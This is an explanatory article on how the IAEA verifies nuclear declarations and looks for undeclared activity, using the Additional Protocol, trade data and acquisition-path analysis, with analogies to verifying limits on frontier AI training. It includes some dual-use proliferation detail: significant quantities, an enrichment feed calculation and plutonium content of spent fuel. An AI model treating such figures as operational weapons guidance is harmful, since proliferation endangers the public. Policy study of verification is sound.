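# How the IAEA uses open sources and trade data to look for undeclared nuclear work, and what this offers AI verification

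## Why checking declared nuclear material was not enough

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, that promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states keep it in peaceful use, through measures it calls safeguards. Until 1991, its inspectors mainly went to the places a government had listed and confirmed that the material there matched the list. Today the IAEA also looks for material and plants that a government has left off the list, using scientific papers, news, satellite images and trade records as well as its own inspections. An agreement to limit advanced AI would face the same difficulty, because a government could show inspectors everything it had declared and hide a second project.

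### What a state has to declare

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all nuclear material in the country under IAEA safeguards. Older agreements covered only named items, such as one imported reactor and its fuel, so a state could legitimately hold other material outside them.

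The newer agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number. A state that signs accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", which in practice means uranium, thorium and plutonium that have left the mining and ore-processing stage. The state must set up a national accounting system for this material, send the IAEA an initial report on all of it within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and then report each change. It also gives the IAEA design information for its nuclear facilities and lets inspectors in.

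The accounting resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The state divides its facilities into material balance areas, and for each one the operator works out the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If it measures only 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Some gap is normal, since no scale is perfect and some material sticks to pipes. The IAEA therefore reports the figure with its limits of accuracy, and the state needs to explain any gap too large to be measurement error.

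To decide how large a loss it must be able to catch, the IAEA uses the significant quantity. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material from which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device. The figure allows for losses in processing, so it is not the same as a critical mass. Each kind of material also has a timeliness goal, which reflects how long a state would need to turn it into something usable in a weapon. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, give the values that guided inspections:

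| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

The 25 kg in the third row counts only the isotope uranium-235, so a state would need 50 kg of uranium enriched to 50 percent to hold one significant quantity. People often shorten the row to "25 kg of highly enriched uranium", which is less precise.

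### Inspection facility by facility

For each facility, the IAEA aimed to detect the removal of one significant quantity within the time allowed. Inspectors compared the operator's books with the state's reports, counted and weighed items, took samples for laboratory analysis, and put seals and cameras on material that was not supposed to move. INFCIRC/153 limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" within a facility. Inspectors normally gave at least 24 hours' notice where there was plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere, although INFCIRC/153 also allowed some unannounced visits. It capped routine inspection of a reactor at one sixth of a person-year per year.

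The IAEA had considered the possibility of hidden plants. Its timeliness goals even assumed them, since a state that diverted plutonium from a declared store would need somewhere secret to process it. But according to a Belfer Center paper on the safeguards system, the IAEA expected any secret programme to have links to the declared one, so that watching the declared one closely would expose it. A programme with no such links was a known gap. Carlson and colleagues recount that officials believed inspectors could not detect such a programme with the methods of the time. Officials also thought that states would never let inspectors search their territory for secret sites, and that governments with intelligence services would tell the IAEA if they found something.

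These beliefs were reasonable, but they left the IAEA's annual conclusions covering only the nuclear material under its safeguards. For 1990, the IAEA concluded that this material had remained in peaceful activities or was otherwise adequately accounted for. Noah Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* shows that this wording had hardly changed since 1979.

The IAEA later distinguished between the correctness and completeness of a declaration. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. Suppose a state declares 100 fuel rods in one storehouse. Inspectors count 100 rods, measure a sample, and find that the figures match, so the declaration is correct. But if the state has another 20 rods in an unlisted warehouse, the declaration is incomplete. Inspectors could count the rods in the storehouse every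 week, with better instruments, and never learn about the other 20.

Mayhew holds that the IAEA had the authority to look for undeclared material all along. The text of INFCIRC/153 supports him, since it applies safeguards to "all" nuclear material, and its negotiators rejected a proposal to limit safeguards to the material a state reported. Mayhew reports two explanations for why the IAEA still focused on declared facilities. One is that this was a practical choice. The other, from an interview with the safeguards specialist Valery Bytchkov, is that the first part of INFCIRC/153 contains a broad principle, but the second part, which sets out the working procedures, inherited its focus on individual facilities from older agreements. Bytchkov has a point about the procedures. The main tool for going beyond declared locations was the special inspection, which requires consultation with the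 state and, for extra access, its agreement. Before 1992 the IAEA had formally invoked it three times, always at declared locations.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, the declared facilities at Tuwaitha, a large nuclear research centre. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by one of the chief inspectors, estimates that these areas covered not much more than a quarter of the site. An account published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States says that inspectors were heavily escorted and could not tell what went on behind earth banks 30 to 40 metres high. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but nobody had given the IAEA firm information about it.

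After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare all material and equipment usable for nuclear weapons, and told the IAEA to carry out on-site inspections. The first team arrived in May and soon located most of the nuclear material that had been under safeguards before the war, so the check on declared material was largely reassuring. But at Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose.

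The next clues came from outside the IAEA. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first team left. Veterans of the wartime American bomb project studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya, and the evidence pointed to calutrons, machines that use powerful magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The second team looked for the discs. According to an IAEA report on that mission, Iraqi authorities denied access at two sites, Abu Ghraib and Falluja, and removed material after the chief inspector ordered that nothing be moved. During one standoff at a military camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back exit. Colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with calutron parts.

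On 7 July 1991 Iraq admitted to three separate methods of uranium enrichment and to work on separating plutonium. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported to the IAEA. By the IAEA's table that is almost 40 significant quantities, though Iraq would have had to enrich the uranium before using it in a bomb. Documents that inspectors seized in Baghdad in September showed a large and well-funded effort to design a nuclear weapon. Mayhew cites an estimate that the programme, if left alone, could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993.

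The 1991 inspections in Iraq are good evidence of what routine safeguards had missed, but much weaker evidence of what inspectors can normally find. The teams worked in a defeated country under a Security Council mandate, with photographs and tips from national intelligence services, and they still met obstruction. No ordinary safeguards agreement gives inspectors comparable powers or intelligence. Carlson and colleagues note that before the war the IAEA could in principle have asked for a special inspection, but it had no location to name in the request. More visits to the declared buildings at Tuwaitha would not have revealed one. But some of the hidden uranium had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, so at least part of the programme had left traces in other countries.

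### South Africa and North Korea

Before 1991, the IAEA verified that a state's initial report was correct and then moved on to routine accounting. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform programme that followed Iraq, wrote in an article for the IAEA (2003) that the agency had tacitly assumed the report was complete. It first dropped that assumption with South Africa, which had produced nuclear weapons before giving them up. When South Africa came under a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 1991, the IAEA's member states asked the Director General to verify that its inventory was complete.

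Inspectors went through the operating histories of South African plants, compared the declared facilities and amounts of material with the IAEA's other information, and investigated each mismatch until they could explain it. The work was slow and difficult. Hooper attributes its success to the authorities' high degree of cooperation, and adds that such an exercise can require access to people and places that a state has no legal duty to provide.

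North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors checking its initial report found signs that it had reprocessed more reactor fuel than it had declared, and so had probably separated more plutonium. American satellite images pointed to a site where waste from that work might be stored. Samples of the waste could have shown how much reprocessing had taken place, but North Korea refused access. The IAEA requested a special inspection in February 1993, and after North Korea refused again, the IAEA's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance.

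The Belfer Center paper argues that the North Korean case was not a failure of safeguards, because the discrepancy came to light when inspections had barely begun. That seems right as far as detection goes. The inspectors' measurements showed that something was missing, and another country's satellite imagery suggested where to look. The IAEA had lacked this combination in Iraq. But ten years later, Hooper wrote that the IAEA still could not draw any conclusion about the completeness of North Korea's initial report. Inspectors can establish that a declaration is incomplete and still be unable to determine how much is missing if the state denies them access.

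### Programme 93+2 and the three streams of information

In February 1992, the IAEA Board affirmed that comprehensive safeguards agreements cover undeclared material as well as declared. That settled the principle for most purposes, but inspectors still needed a way to find undeclared material. Director General Hans Blix had told the Board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blind and that the crucial element was information about where to look.

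In December 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, so named because it started in 1993 and was to finish in time for the NPT conference two years later. Its staff sorted the possible reforms by whether the IAEA already had the legal authority to carry them out. Carlson and colleagues list four measures in the first group:

- fuller analysis of all safeguards-related information about a state
- earlier delivery of design information for facilities, with repeat checks for misuse
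- environmental sampling at declared facilities, which can pick up minute traces of nuclear material
- unannounced inspections

The first of these measures needed no access to the country, and the others concerned facilities that inspectors could already enter. The IAEA could proceed with this group from June 1995. The second group required wider declarations from states and access to places beyond the declared facilities. The IAEA wanted new legal authority for these measures, and in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state may choose to accept.

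Of the four measures, the analysis of information probably changed the IAEA's work the most. The IAEA glossary now divides this information into three streams. The first is what the state provides, such as accounting reports and answers to questions. The second comes from the IAEA's own verification, from measurements in the field to calculations at headquarters. The third is all other relevant information, which consists of open sources and what other states or organisations volunteer. Open-source information is neither classified nor proprietary, and includes commercial satellite images the IAEA buys.

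According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, a short public description of the process, states provide the great majority of the information used, and third parties volunteer a very small part. Analysts check whether a state's reports agree with one another, then whether they agree with all the other information, and ask the state to explain any mismatch. Hooper likens an unexplained inconsistency, which is now used to judge whether a state's declarations are complete, to an unexplained gap in the accounts, which has long been used to judge whether they are correct. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a gap in the accounts is a number of kilograms with an error range, whereas someone has to interpret an odd purchase or an unexplained building.

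In the early 2000s, IAEA documents began to refer to "information-driven safeguards", meaning safeguards planned and judged using all relevant information about a state rather than a fixed inspection checklist. The IAEA kept the practice but, Mayhew reports, later dropped the term because it led some states to fear that irrelevant or unverified information would influence the conclusions.

### The question for AI

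Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers create such a model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data. They do this in data centres that hold thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for training and running AI models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022.

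A compute threshold is an amount of computation or computing capacity above which a rule applies. For example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a numerical precision common in training, so 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would reach the EU's figure in about a month. The threshold is a little like a significant quantity because it gives verifiers an amount that is enough to matter, although the 8 kg of plutonium is based on what a bomb requires and the 10²⁵ operations on a judgement about which models deserve attention.

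Suppose states agreed to declare large stocks of AI chips and keep training runs below some threshold. A government, or a company under its protection, could run a secret frontier project that trained a model above the threshold. It could use a declared data centre and pass the training run off as ordinary commercial work, in which case inspectors would have to find out whether the site's declaration was true. Or it could put the chips in an undeclared building. Inspectors might then see nothing wrong however closely they monitored the declared data centres, which is the same problem that arose in Iraq.

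As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of frontier AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't limit chips or training. The AI Act is binding in the European Union, but it imposes duties on models above its training-compute threshold rather than banning them. No state therefore has to declare its AI chips or training runs to an international inspectorate, and a secret project would not currently breach any such duty. The IAEA could call Iraq's uranium undeclared because Iraq had agreed years earlier to declare all of it.

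## What states declare under the Additional Protocol

Iraq's safeguards agreement required it to declare its uranium but not the workshops that built its calutrons, because those workshops held no nuclear material. The Additional Protocol closes much of this gap. A state that accepts one makes a further declaration about research, factories, buildings, mines and trade, and lets inspectors into more places. The model text, INFCIRC/540, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints in its NPT briefing book, has 18 articles and two annexes. Where the protocol conflicts with the state's safeguards agreement, the protocol prevails.

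### The contents of the declaration

Article 2 lists what the state declares, and Article 3 sets the deadlines. These are the main entries:

| What the state declares | When |
|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, if the state is involved in it | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Every building on each nuclear site, with its use and a map | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Location and scale of the manufacturing listed in Annex I | Within 180 days, then yearly |
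| Uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Stocks above 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| General plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Exports of equipment and materials listed in Annex II | Quarterly, within 60 days of the quarter's end |
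| Imports of Annex II items | Only if the IAEA asks, within 60 days |

The 180 days run from the protocol's entry into force. Yearly updates are due by 15 May and cover the previous calendar year. A state with no changes to report has to confirm that there are none.

The fuel cycle is the chain of industrial steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel. Research on it matters because a state can make a lot of progress without using any uranium. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) give the example of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, which engineers can develop to an advanced level before putting any uranium in them. In its declaration, the state describes each project only in general terms, and it can leave out basic science and work on medical or agricultural uses.

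The guidelines offer two questions for deciding whether to declare a research project. Would the research, if it succeeded, have a direct application? And would that application help to develop one of the listed nuclear processes? The answer to both is yes for a study of chemical reaction rates for a plant that will reprocess spent fuel, so the state should declare it. A state need not declare similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope, because the answer to the second question is no. This distinction is sensible, but a government could avoid declaring reprocessing research by describing it as medical research.

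Annex I lists 15 activities, including making centrifuge rotor tubes, heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite, and building hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. It also covers electromagnetic isotope separators, which include calutrons, so a protocol would have obliged Iraq to declare those workshops. A state reports only what its factories make, not everything they could make. Annex II draws on an existing export-control list and covers specialised nuclear equipment and materials that cross borders. Many ordinary industrial goods that are also useful in a nuclear programme are on neither list. The IAEA Board can amend both annexes on expert advice, and changes take effect four months later.

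The entry on buildings would have helped at Tuwaitha, where inspectors routinely saw only a fraction of the site. However, the state itself draws the boundary of each site, which weakens the entry. The protocol limits this freedom a little by requiring a site to include certain service buildings next to a facility, such as hot cells and waste stores. But a state could still leave an innocent-looking building just outside the fence off its site map.

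### Private research and "every reasonable effort"

The protocol requires the state to provide the information listed in the table, but Article 2 requires it only to "make every reasonable effort" to provide two other kinds. The first is information about private research on enrichment, on reprocessing, or on processing waste that contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The second is information about activities at a place outside a nuclear site, which the IAEA can ask for when it has identified the place and suspects it is connected to the site's work.

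The weaker duty exists because a government may not know what every company in its territory is doing. But the private category is small, because under the guidelines the state is involved if it owns, funds, administers or licenses the work. In one of their examples, a private sponsor pays for a laser enrichment study, but the state must declare it in full because a government laboratory carries it out.

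The difference matters most when a declaration leaves something out. If a state fails to declare a project at its own laboratory, the state is responsible. If a private firm ran the project, the state can reply that it made reasonable enquiries and learned nothing, and the IAEA then has to argue about how hard the state tried. The protocol does not define "reasonable". An AI agreement that copied this wording would be weak on private companies, which do most frontier AI development.

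### Complementary access

Under Article 2, the IAEA can ask a state to amplify or clarify anything it has declared. It can also send inspectors. The protocol calls these visits complementary access, and the grounds for a visit depend on the place:

| Place | Ground for the visit | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site; declared mines, stocks and waste locations | To check that nothing there is undeclared | No alternative provided for |
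| Decommissioned facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | No alternative provided for |
| Declared research and manufacturing locations outside nuclear sites | To resolve a question or inconsistency | It must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Any other place the IAEA names | To resolve a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | It must try to offer adjacent places or other means |

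The last row of the table allows inspectors to take samples of, for example, soil, water or dust, but only to resolve a question or inconsistency connected with the state's declaration. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the matter. This is narrower than the right to make snap inspections of undeclared sites that press reports often describe. Sampling across a whole region, which might find a plant whose location nobody knew, requires prior approval from the IAEA Board.

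The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with its reasons. If inspectors are already visiting a nuclear site and want to see another part of it, the notice can be two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. A day is long enough to move a lot of equipment, as the convoys in Iraq showed, but removing every particle of uranium from a building is much harder. State officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them.

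Before asking for a visit to resolve a question, the IAEA normally gives the state a chance to explain. It can skip this step if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance. The agency also may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify the declaration, so inspectors cannot go through it entry by entry, as they would with a list of fuel rods. They need other information to decide where to look.

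Many of these places hold secrets that a state or company may legitimately protect. A centrifuge workshop is an obvious case, since a visitor who learned the design could help another country to build one. The state can therefore ask for managed access, which means agreed restrictions on what inspectors see and do. It might cover a machine, for instance, while letting inspectors take dust samples from the floor around it. Article 7 allows such restrictions for three purposes:

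- to stop the spread of information useful for making weapons
- to meet safety or security requirements
- to protect commercial secrets

The restrictions must still let inspectors obtain credible assurance that the place contains nothing undeclared. This is a good principle, but the state and the IAEA have to work out case by case how much inspectors need to see. The guidelines encourage states to identify sensitive places in the declaration itself, so that some of the argument happens before inspectors arrive.

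### How a false declaration can still help

A government with a secret programme will presumably lie in the new declarations as well, but it must make many more specific statements, and other evidence can contradict each of them.

The IAEA's guidelines include sample entries for an invented country, Ruritania. Its working plants can produce about 391 tonnes of uranium concentrate a year, and it declares an output of 250 tonnes. If it ran the plants at full capacity and hid the other 141 tonnes, it would be hiding about 14 significant quantities of natural uranium each year. Ruritania would still have to enrich this uranium or irradiate it in a reactor before it could make a weapon.

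To keep the secret, Ruritania would also have to leave the extra uranium out of its declared stocks. If it sold some abroad, the buyer's government might report the purchase. If it enriched the uranium at home, it would need centrifuges, and another sample entry gives its factory's output of centrifuge rotor tubes as 20, against a capacity of 200 a year. Satellite images of the mine, a supplier's sales records or particles on a workshop floor could each conflict with one of these entries. Such evidence would only have to show that something Ruritania had declared was false, even if it didn't reveal the secret plant.

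The contradiction can also give the IAEA legal grounds for a visit. Without a protocol, an undeclared centrifuge workshop might be suspicious but would not in itself breach the declaration rules. With a protocol, the state must declare the workshop. If it does, the IAEA can ask to visit when a question arises. If it doesn't, the omission raises a question about whether the declaration is complete, which is one of the grounds for complementary access.

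This works only if someone has evidence that contradicts the declaration. A state that used its own uranium, bought nothing traceable abroad and published nothing could submit a false but consistent declaration. Honest states also make mistakes, and when the IAEA revised its guidelines, it acknowledged that the rules on research had proved unclear in practice. A single mismatch is therefore enough to justify an enquiry but not an accusation.

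### The Voluntary Reporting Scheme

States began sending the IAEA more trade information before the Additional Protocol existed. Since 1993, states in the Voluntary Reporting Scheme have reported exports and imports of nuclear material beyond what their safeguards agreements require, as well as trade in specialised nuclear equipment. States have no legal duty to take part, although a speaker at the 1993 IAEA General Conference described the scheme as "universal reporting" by importers and exporters.

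According to Hansard (1993), for example, a British minister told Parliament that his department would report every quarter on licensed transfers of nuclear equipment to countries outside the European Community. The European Commission was reporting exports of nuclear material on behalf of all twelve member states.

The protocol later made part of this reporting compulsory for the states that accept it. The voluntary scheme remains useful for states without a protocol and for information that the protocol does not require. It can also give the IAEA both the exporter's and the importer's reports of a shipment without a special request, so analysts can match them. But a state planning to deceive the IAEA can decline to report.

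### Which states have a protocol

Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna told the IAEA Board on 9 June 2026 that 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Another six states, the five nuclear-weapon states and India, had a protocol but no comprehensive agreement as of June 2025 (IAEA, 2025), which brings the total to 146. The latest states to join were Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2025 and Guinea and Somalia in 2026, according to the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026).

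Several important states have no additional protocol in force. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies list for the end of 2025, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela had not signed one, while Algeria, Belarus, Iran, Malaysia, Myanmar and Tunisia had signed but not brought their protocols into force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) records that Iran applied its protocol provisionally from January 2016, under its nuclear deal with major powers, and stopped in February 2021.

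Brazil's lack of an Additional Protocol is a significant gap because the country enriches uranium. The Hiroshima for Peace project reports that Brazil opposes treating a voluntary instrument as the standard for safeguards. Brazil is legally right that each state can choose whether to adopt a protocol, although a protocol is binding once in force. But Japan and the European Union call a safeguards agreement and a protocol together the current verification standard. Japan argues that without a protocol, the IAEA cannot give credible assurance that a state as a whole has nothing undeclared.

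Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and a planned nuclear deal with the United States would add short-notice visits as a partial substitute for the Additional Protocol. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters story from November 2026, inspectors would give two hours' notice if they were already on a covered site and 24 hours' otherwise. These match the protocol's notice periods but would apply only at declared sites. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi called the arrangement "very satisfactory". It may well improve on the safeguards agreement alone, but it would not help inspectors examine a suspicious building elsewhere in the country.

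### The nuclear-weapon states

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States qualify, and the treaty does not require any of them to accept safeguards. They accept safeguards only under voluntary arrangements, in which each state offers certain civilian facilities and the IAEA selects some of them to inspect.

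The voluntary agreements grew out of an objection in 1967, when, according to the US State Department, Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon states of the European Community opposed a treaty that would impose safeguards on them alone. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) explains that the agreements were meant to show other countries that safeguards would not put those countries at a commercial disadvantage.

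All five nuclear-weapon states also have Additional Protocols, but each wrote its own version. The United States adopted the full model text and added a national security exclusion, which it can invoke without giving a reason. France and the United Kingdom allowed complementary access but limited their declarations mainly to work done for or with non-nuclear-weapon states. (The United Kingdom replaced its protocol at the end of 2020.) Russia and China limited their declarations similarly and left out complementary access.

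As Uribe and colleagues point out, the Russian and Chinese protocols aim to prevent the spread of weapons to other countries. A Russian export report, for example, could expose a false declaration by the importer. But the protocols were not meant to show that Russia or China had declared all its own nuclear work. The American protocol gives inspectors much more, including complementary access, but its national security exclusion bars them from military work. So neither the United States nor China, home to the leading frontier AI developers, has given the IAEA the right to check all of its nuclear work.

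## How the IAEA reaches a judgement about a whole state

Each year the IAEA has to draw one conclusion about a state from that state's declarations, inspectors' results and whatever else the agency has learned. In 2025 inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications across 191 states, and the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

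Under the state-level concept, the IAEA considers a state as a whole when it plans safeguards and draws conclusions. *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), an IAEA Board paper usually cited as GOV/2013/38, sets out the procedure. Staff work out how the state could obtain material for a weapon, decide which steps they need to be able to detect, and choose ways of detecting them. Then they compare what they find with what the state has declared.

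### The Physical Model

To recognise signs of a hidden plant, an analyst has to know what such a plant needs and what it gives off. In the 1990s IAEA staff and experts from member states put this knowledge into an internal reference work, the Physical Model. It describes every known process for turning uranium or thorium from the ground into material usable in a weapon. It has to include old and inefficient methods. Few people were looking for calutrons in Iraq, partly because most specialists thought they were obsolete.

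For each process, the Physical Model lists indicators, which are things an outsider might observe if a state were using or developing that process. They include special equipment, ordinary industrial goods that the process needs, materials, research, and by-products such as waste. The experts graded the indicators as strong, medium or weak. A strong indicator nearly always accompanies the process and rarely appears without it. A centrifuge rotor tube is a strong indicator of enrichment, while a vacuum pump is a weak one because many industries use them.

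The grading matters because a long list of weak indicators can look alarming and still be little evidence of a secret centrifuge plant. To use invented figures, suppose that 95 in 100 states with a secret plant and 90 in 100 states without one would buy vacuum pumps. Buying pumps would then raise the odds of a secret plant by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. If 95 in 100 states with a plant but only 1 in 100 without one would buy a certain rotor part, buying it would raise the odds by a factor of 95.

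### From acquisition paths to an inspection plan

An acquisition path is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain material usable in a nuclear weapon. For each state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, IAEA staff list every path that is technically plausible given the state's nuclear industry and skills. Some steps might take place at declared facilities and others at secret ones. The analysis ends once the material is in a form suitable for a weapon, so it doesn't cover the weapon's design. Staff also don't judge whether the government wants a weapon.

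The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the example of a state that has declared a research reactor and a plant that converts uranium from one chemical form to another. The state could take uranium from the plant, shape it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and extract the plutonium at a second secret site. Staff would set a technical objective for each step, such as "detect undeclared reprocessing".

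The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a more standardised way of ranking the paths, which the agency has had since 2024. Staff estimate how long the state would need to complete each path and classify it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). To keep the estimates consistent, they use a model of a secret plant with standard times for processing one significant quantity. Each path then gets a coverage goal, which is higher if the path is short or involves sensitive material such as separated plutonium. Staff then set a performance target for each technical objective, so that the targets together meet the coverage goals for all the paths.

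Staff then choose measures for each objective. These can be inspections, cameras, complementary access or work at headquarters, such as reading research papers. Where possible, the plan names more than one measure per objective, so that staff can compare costs or switch if one proves impractical. The finished plan, tailored to the state, is called a state-level approach, and staff carry it out through an annual schedule.

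Six state-specific factors influence the plan:

- the type of safeguards agreement, and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about the state
- the state's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of its national or regional system for nuclear accounting
- whether the IAEA can use measures such as remote monitoring there
- how well the state and the IAEA cooperate
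- the IAEA's experience of applying safeguards there

This differs greatly from the Safeguards Criteria, the inspection rules of the late 1980s, which assumed that any state might have everything else it needed to make a bomb. Inspectors therefore checked a spent fuel pond in much the same way whether the country had no relevant skills or decades of plutonium research.

### An example: Calland

Take an invented country, Calland, with a uranium mine, one power reactor and no declared enrichment. It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The mine produces 300 tonnes of uranium a year, all for export, and Calland imports low-enriched fuel for the reactor. Three plausible paths are:

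1. **Enrichment:** divert uranium from the mine and enrich it in a secret centrifuge plant.
2. **Spent fuel:** take spent fuel from the power reactor and extract its plutonium in a secret reprocessing plant.
3. **Secret reactor:** divert uranium from the mine, irradiate it in a small secret reactor that runs on natural uranium, and reprocess it.

Each step could leave traces:

| Step | Path | What it might leave visible | Where the IAEA might see it |
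|---|---|---|---|
| Divert uranium from the mine | 1, 3 | More digging and waste than the declared output explains | Satellite images, compared with Calland's declaration |
| Convert it to the gas that centrifuges need | 1 | Orders for hydrogen fluoride and corrosion-resistant equipment | Trade records |
| Build centrifuges | 1 | Orders for high-strength steel or carbon fibre; papers on fast-spinning rotors | Reports of refused exports; scientific papers |
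| Run the centrifuges | 1 | Uranium particles unlike those in the imported fuel | Dust samples from complementary access |
| Remove spent fuel from the reactor's pond | 2 | Missing fuel; a heavy shielded container on the move | Inspectors' counts, seals and cameras |
| Build and run a secret reactor | 3 | Orders for pure graphite or heavy water; waste heat | Trade records; satellite images |
| Reprocess the fuel | 2, 3 | Thick-walled buildings; orders for solvents; traces of plutonium | Satellite images; trade records; dust samples |

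The first row is harder to detect than it looks. To make one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium at 90 percent enrichment, Calland would need 27.8 kg of product. If the waste still contained 0.3 percent uranium-235, the natural uranium required would be:

27.8 kg × (90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.71 − 0.3) ≈ 6,100 kg

That is about 6 tonnes, or 2 percent of the mine's annual output. (The IAEA's 10-tonne figure also allows for losses.) Satellite images are unlikely to show a mine's output that precisely, and full nuclear accounting begins only after the ore-processing stage.

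The spent fuel is much easier to watch. A typical spent fuel assembly from a large power reactor contains around 5 kg of plutonium, so Calland would need to remove only two to exceed the 8 kg significant quantity. But each assembly is about four metres long and dangerously radioactive. Inspectors can count the assemblies, and cameras can record any movement.

Suppose Calland's chemists have experience with radioactive materials but nobody there has worked on centrifuges. Staff might then estimate three years for the spent-fuel path and more than five for each of the others. The spent-fuel path would get the highest coverage goal. Detecting reprocessing would also be a priority because two of the paths include it.

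A rough calculation shows how targets for separate steps could combine. The Safeguards Criteria use detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 percent for declared material. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of noticing missing fuel, and analysts have a 20 percent chance of noticing a reprocessing plant. If the two chances are independent, the chance of detecting at least one step is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8), or 92 percent. For the enrichment path, a 20 percent chance of detecting each of four steps would give 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent.

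The second result is much less reliable than the first. Staff can calculate the chance of noticing missing fuel from the number of items they check, but the 20 percent for a secret plant is close to a guess. The IAEA specified the work on undeclared activities "in more general terms" than inspections of declared facilities. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, because if Calland's officials know how to hide an order for steel, they can probably hide an order for hydrogen fluoride too.

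### The state evaluation group

The IAEA has a state evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement in force. A country officer leads each group, and its members have the expertise to assess that state's nuclear industry. The group analyses the acquisition paths, writes the plan and evaluates new information throughout the year.

The IAEA's specialists first check each piece of information separately. For example, they ask whether a scientific paper comes from a reputable journal and whether its results make technical sense. If a laboratory finds unexpected particles in a sample, the specialists look for a wrong label or contamination before they suspect the state.

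The group then checks whether all the information is consistent. Some of the comparisons the IAEA mentions are indirect. For example, if two states run a joint research project, their declarations should agree. Staff also compare a state's declared stock of depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding.

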